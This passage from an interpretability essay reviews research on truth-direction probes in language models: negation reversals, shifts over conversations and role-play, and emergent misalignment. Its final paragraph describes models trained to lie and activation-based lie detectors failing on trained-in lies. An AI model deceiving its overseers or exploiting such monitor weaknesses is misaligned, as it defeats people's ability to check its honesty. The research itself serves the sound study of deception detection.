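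This lets an analyst measure the degree of change. If five of a word's ten nearest neighbours are the same before and after a prompt, the overlap is 50%. The result depends heavily on which words the analyst includes. "Apple" may have entirely new nearest neighbours among the 16 words on the grid but still be closer to "pear" than to most of the full vocabulary.

Grindrod also denies that SAE latents are the parts from which word meanings are built, even when a sum of latents reproduces a word's activations exactly. One could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten columns and rebuild many words from shared columns, without finding any parts of their meanings. He suggests treating latents as further items in the same network of similarities as the words. The latents' directions stay fixed as the model processes text, so the distances between them are the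 same in every context. On this view, a prompt can change what the pattern for "apple" means but not how the latents that describe that pattern are related to each other.

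## A worked case on directions that seem to encode truth

A truth direction is a direction in a layer of a language model along which true statements score higher than false ones. Researchers usually look for one by training a probe on statements that people have labeled true or false, often hoping to detect lies. These scores can reverse when a statement contains the word "not", but choosing a better direction largely fixes this. They can also reverse during a conversation, and a similar correction has not been enough to fix that.

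### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30B. The training statements were about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and few contained a negation. The probes classified statements about scientific facts with 81 to 83% accuracy, but their accuracy was only 37 to 41% on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

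Guessing would score about 50%. Swapping every answer would raise the probes' score from 37% to 63%, so the probes had picked up information related to truth but applied it the wrong way round.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. They recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B at the full stop that ends each statement, in layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They then approximated the activations as

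$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for statements of that kind. The number $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

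A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell the two apart, because $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are equal whenever *p* is +1. It learns a mixture. Suppose the general part contributes 0.5 to the probe's reading and the polarity-sensitive part contributes 1.5:

| Statement | General part | Polarity-sensitive part | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
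| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

With a threshold of zero, the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Of the four explanations for a mismatch, the mixed unit fits this case, because each part follows the same rule in all four rows. An analyst would therefore be wrong to conclude that the direction means "true" in affirmative sentences and "false" in negated ones.

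### Which part is longer

The same equation shows when the reversal should happen. Take a probe that subtracts the average for false affirmative statements from the average for true ones. Its direction is $2(t_G + t_P)$, while true and false negations differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Up to a constant factor, the probe therefore separates negations by

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

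If $t_G$ is longer, the probe works on negations. If $t_P$ is longer, it classifies true negations as false and false ones as true. If the two have equal lengths, it cannot separate true negations from false ones. If the two directions are perpendicular, their squared lengths in the table are 0.5 and 1.5.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This share should be roughly proportional to the direction's squared length. In layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.1. In layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated while $t_P$ faded.

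Their probes behaved as the equation predicts. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, where they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, but scored well in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, between these two ranges, and found that the affirmative direction did not separate true negations from false ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

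This does not cover every case. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes reversed in the last layers of LLaMA 30B, where the general part should have dominated if that model developed in the same way. Their probes were also nonlinear, so the simple equation may not apply to them.

Poulis and colleagues say the early probes captured the polarity of a sentence. But polarity alone could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones. The product $\tau p$ is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed, as with "Paris is not in France". One could therefore label $t_P$ "the statement without 'not' is true", which means the same thing in every row of the table.

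That label makes at least one wrong prediction. Bürger and colleagues report that numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, although they contain no "not". A narrower label, "the two things named belong together", fits both results, because Paris belongs with France but 51 does not belong with 62. Someone could test this label by comparing "Tom has never heard of Paris or France" with "Tom has never heard of Paris or Australia". If the label is right, the first should score higher along $t_P$, even though neither sentence places Paris in a country.

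### How far the corrected direction works

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the polarity-sensitive part. The average difference between true and false is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2(t_G + t_P) + 2(t_G - t_P)\right] = 2\,t_G$$

Including a few negated statements in the training data is not enough to make a probe reliable on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to roughly 16,000 other statements, and accuracy on negated scientific facts rose to only 53–60%.

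Bürger and colleagues balanced the two kinds of statement in the training data and tested each probe on a subject absent from that data. Their method scored 93.9%, and ordinary logistic regression on the same balanced data scored 94.5%, so the balance seems to matter more than the method. On statements joined by "and" or "or", their method scored 75.1% and logistic regression 70.2%.

Their method had a larger advantage on lies that the model itself produced. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. The method correctly classified 95% of the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

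True and false statements about cities remained separable after $t_G$ and $t_P$ were removed from the activations. The model must therefore have other features that correlate with truth for that subject, and a probe trained on one subject can easily use them.

The direction also fails on statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contain information related to the right answer. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements are also longer, and the probes may have learned features particular to each task. These failures are a reason to narrow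 the label "true", but they are not evidence that the direction has a different content on hard statements.

Changing the prompt can also move the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, though directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another. As with the graphs that Matsutani and colleagues studied, an analyst who kept the old probe could wrongly conclude that the information was lost when it had only moved.

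Position in the text also affects how well probes generalize. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes generalized well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation greatly improved the results, which suggests that the problem was partly where the probe took its reading.

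### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They ran each question twice, once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. A probe trained on these activations could separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

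To follow the probe through a conversation, they used a margin score. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right]$$

A negative margin means that the non-factual answers score higher overall. The subtraction removes any shift that affects both answers equally. Suppose the factual answer to a question is no, and "No" scores +2 while "Yes" scores −2, so the margin is 4. If a conversation changes the scores to −3 for "No" and −1 for "Yes", both answers score as non-factual, but the margin of −2 shows that their order has also reversed.

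In the first test, a short prompt has the user declare that it is opposite day and ask for the opposite of every real answer. The probe then separated the two answers much less well. After two sample questions with wrong answers, the margin became negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that they had mislabeled the direction. It might track the answer the model is expected to give, which is normally the factual one because training rewards factual answers. They therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day versions of the questions included in its training examples, still labeling the factual answers as factual. These examples should cancel any part of the direction that tracks the expected answer, just as balanced negations cancel the polarity-sensitive part.

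### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The refitted direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, which a team member had published with a co-author in 2024, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them, although it had not. They tested both general facts and questions about each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

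The margin for general facts stayed positive throughout, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives their accuracy:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
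| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the reversal was similar.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- After science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request, the margin changed much less, even when the story was about a conscious language model.
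- When the model criticised its earlier answers at the end of the chakras conversation, the margin moved back towards the factual answers but did not fully recover.

The reversal also seems to depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version changed little. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but the researchers could not use it for the longer conversations because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right before any conversation.

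### Three labels for the direction

The direction in Gemma could have one stable content throughout, if some label predicts when the readings reverse. Three candidates make different predictions for the refitted direction:

| Situation | "True" | "What the model is expected to answer" | "What the current speaker holds true" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts on opposite day | holds | reverses | holds | holds, after the refit |
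| General facts after the two conversations | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| The conversation's own topic | holds | reverses | reverses | reverses |
| Two speakers in an argument | holds | alternates | alternates | alternates |
| The story's topic | holds | mostly holds | mostly holds | changes a little |

The third label fits every row. Someone playing the opposite-day game still knows the facts, but a character who claims to be a god presumably believes the claim. Lampinen and colleagues similarly suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and warn against treating the change as a change of belief.

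If the direction means "true", the argument between two speakers is hard to explain as model error, because the readings changed sides whenever the speaker changed. The chakra case is easier to explain this way, since the direction could still mean "true" while the model gets chakras wrong after a misleading conversation. Lormand's standard allows for such errors because only a failure under good conditions counts against a label.

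The third label has two weaknesses. The researchers trained the direction to pass the test in the first row, so that test is not independent. The label also describes results that were already known, so it still needs to be tested in contexts that were not used to write it.

### Models that play Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide such contexts in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 that the character would have rejected. If truth directions in general encode what the current speaker holds true, they should classify the aether statement as true when the model plays Darwin.

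It did not, and the clearest figures are for models that the researchers fine-tuned on 300 answers in character. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training added only 0.05 to the score of falsehoods that the character believed, bringing it to 0.43. Statements that are true today and that the character also accepted scored 0.86. The models answered 98.4% of questions about identity in character, but they stood by the false claims only 14.2% of the time when challenged.

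Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those the character would reject. The probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. A probe can therefore decode what a character would accept, but along a different direction from truth.

The role had some effect on the truth probe's scores. A prompt describing the character lowered scores for all kinds of statement, by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected, 1.61 for truths the character accepted, and 0.91 for falsehoods the character believed. This narrowed the gap between the last two groups by 0.70, but the truths still scored higher. Part of such shifts may have little to do with the role. When the prompt used biographical facts instead of a description, falsehoods the character believed rose by 0.88 relative to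 those it would have rejected, but unrelated encyclopaedia facts also produced relative rises of 0.33 to 0.36.

These results conflict with the third label, unless the two studies measured different things. Gemma's probe was trained on answers to questions, and Llama's on plain statements. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, but report that moving them to the model's turn made no significant difference.

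The contexts also differ in what the model has already asserted, which may matter more. In the chakras conversation, the model makes claims about chakras over several turns, while the description of Darwin covers his manner and the limits of his knowledge without mentioning the aether. A fourth label, "fits what this speaker has already asserted", would explain why the chakras conversation reversed the readings and the Darwin description barely changed them. Someone could test this by having the model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns and then applying both kinds of probe.

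Heavier training moved the truth readings further. Training the model on a character's outlook and on descriptions of itself in character raised the readings for the accepted falsehoods by 0.124. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Training on harmful medical advice raised the readings for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of its false statements in a test covering many subjects.

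Unlike a conversation, such training changes the network's weights. After emergent misalignment, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original, so the researchers trained new probes for each altered model. The original probe gave lifts at least as large as the new probes did.

### Probes frozen after the first answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tests a related label, the answer that the model keeps. Tran trained a probe to tell from the model's first answer to a quiz question whether that answer was correct. He then applied the frozen probe to the model's second answer, after the user had asked again, agreed, or suggested another answer. The table gives the average change in the probe's output, which runs from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-7B. The two middle columns show the change we would expect under each label.

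| What the model did | "Correct" | "The answer the model keeps" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a wrong answer when asked again | no change | rise | +0.38 |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the correct one | rise | rise | +0.64 |
| Switched from a correct answer to a wrong one | fall | no fall | −0.35 |

The first row counts against the label "correct", since asking again provides no evidence for a wrong answer. The last row fits poorly with the other label, because the model now gives the wrong answer.

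The probe's training may explain all three rows. The probe had learned to separate correct from wrong first answers to these questions perfectly, so wrong answers must have started with low outputs and correct ones with high outputs. Almost any change in the activations would then raise the low outputs and lower the high ones.

Tran reduced this problem by scoring questions that the probe had never seen. For repeated wrong answers, the rise in the probe's output shrank only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B, to 0.32, and was 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. The effect did not hold up in the other four models, though all four had shown it on the training questions. Tran ran no interventions, so the study cannot show whether the probe's direction affects the answer. At most, it shows that in two models the output of a probe trained on correctness rises when the model repeats a mistake.

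### Whether the content changes

None of these experiments establishes a real change of content. A researcher would have to search for another direction whose content stays stable, and find none. Lampinen and colleagues searched for such a direction for opposite day, but did not add role-play conversations to the probe's training data.

The negation case suggests training a probe on several role-play conversations, with the factual answers always labeled as factual, and testing it on a conversation about a new topic. If the margin stayed positive there, the earlier direction was probably a mixture of factuality and something related to the role. This outcome is plausible because there is a separate direction for what a character would endorse. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the information could be encoded nonlinearly or the model might no longer represent the facts at that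 point.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labeled answers and looks for a direction along which a question's two answers have opposite values. After the longer conversations, it often did worse than chance even on general facts, so it was less reliable than the ordinary probe.

Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that predicts, just before the model answers, whether the right answer is "yes". Steering along it in an empty conversation made the model answer "yes" more often, as expected. After the chakras conversation, the same steering had the opposite effect and made the model answer "no" more often. But steering had similar effects before and after the consciousness conversation.

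This may be a case of changed use, but it provides little evidence about the factuality direction, because the steering experiment used another direction at an earlier position. The factuality readings come from a point where the model already has its answer, so the researchers could not easily test whether the factuality direction affects that answer. They also acknowledge that they tried few conversations and concepts, that asking a question may change the role, and that they do not know what causes the reversals.

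### Whether a truth probe finds beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data would solve the problem. A probe learns to predict the labels people give its training statements, and people can label only statements whose truth they can settle. That excludes, for example, the claims that France is hexagonal and that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment. Among the remaining statements, truth nearly coincides with many other properties, so the probe may have learned to detect "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community" instead of truth.

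A researcher can rule out some of these properties with further examples. For instance, balanced negations rule out "true and contains no negation". But separating "true" from "accepted by the scientific community" requires statements on which the scientific community is wrong, and nobody can confidently label many such statements. The characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' study help separate present-day truth from one alternative, "believed by people of a given period".

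Methods without marked statements have a different weakness. Contrast-consistent search requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. For any statement *x* and any property *P*, however,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P) = 1$$

"True and commonly believed" therefore passes the test, just as "true" does. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on the last layer of LLaMA 30B, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", and its accuracy was close to chance.

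Even a probe that always gave the right answer might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his beliefs, because he acts on his own predictions. A probe could similarly extract the truth from activations that the model uses in some other way.

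Sturgeon and colleagues adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for when a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The first condition is the easiest to meet, and the corrected direction meets it for simple factual statements. The second resembles Freiesleben's requirement of an effect on the output. As some evidence of use, they cite experiments by Li and others (2023) in which changing activations along a truth direction made a model more truthful. But the directions in Gemma have not been tested this way at the point where their readings reverse.

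The third condition, that a real representation must be able to misrepresent, makes the conversations harder to judge. The reversed readings on chakras are misrepresentations if the direction represents truth, but correct if it represents what the speaker has asserted. We can tell which readings are errors only if we have an independent reason for choosing one content over the other.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They regard the question as largely empirical, because keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text.

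This doubt matters for anyone who wants to use such probes as lie detectors. *Did you lie* describes a 2026 test on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie, with evidence from the models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities performed much worse when the lying came from training. A label such as "the model is lying" that fits when lies are prompted may therefore fail when they come from training.
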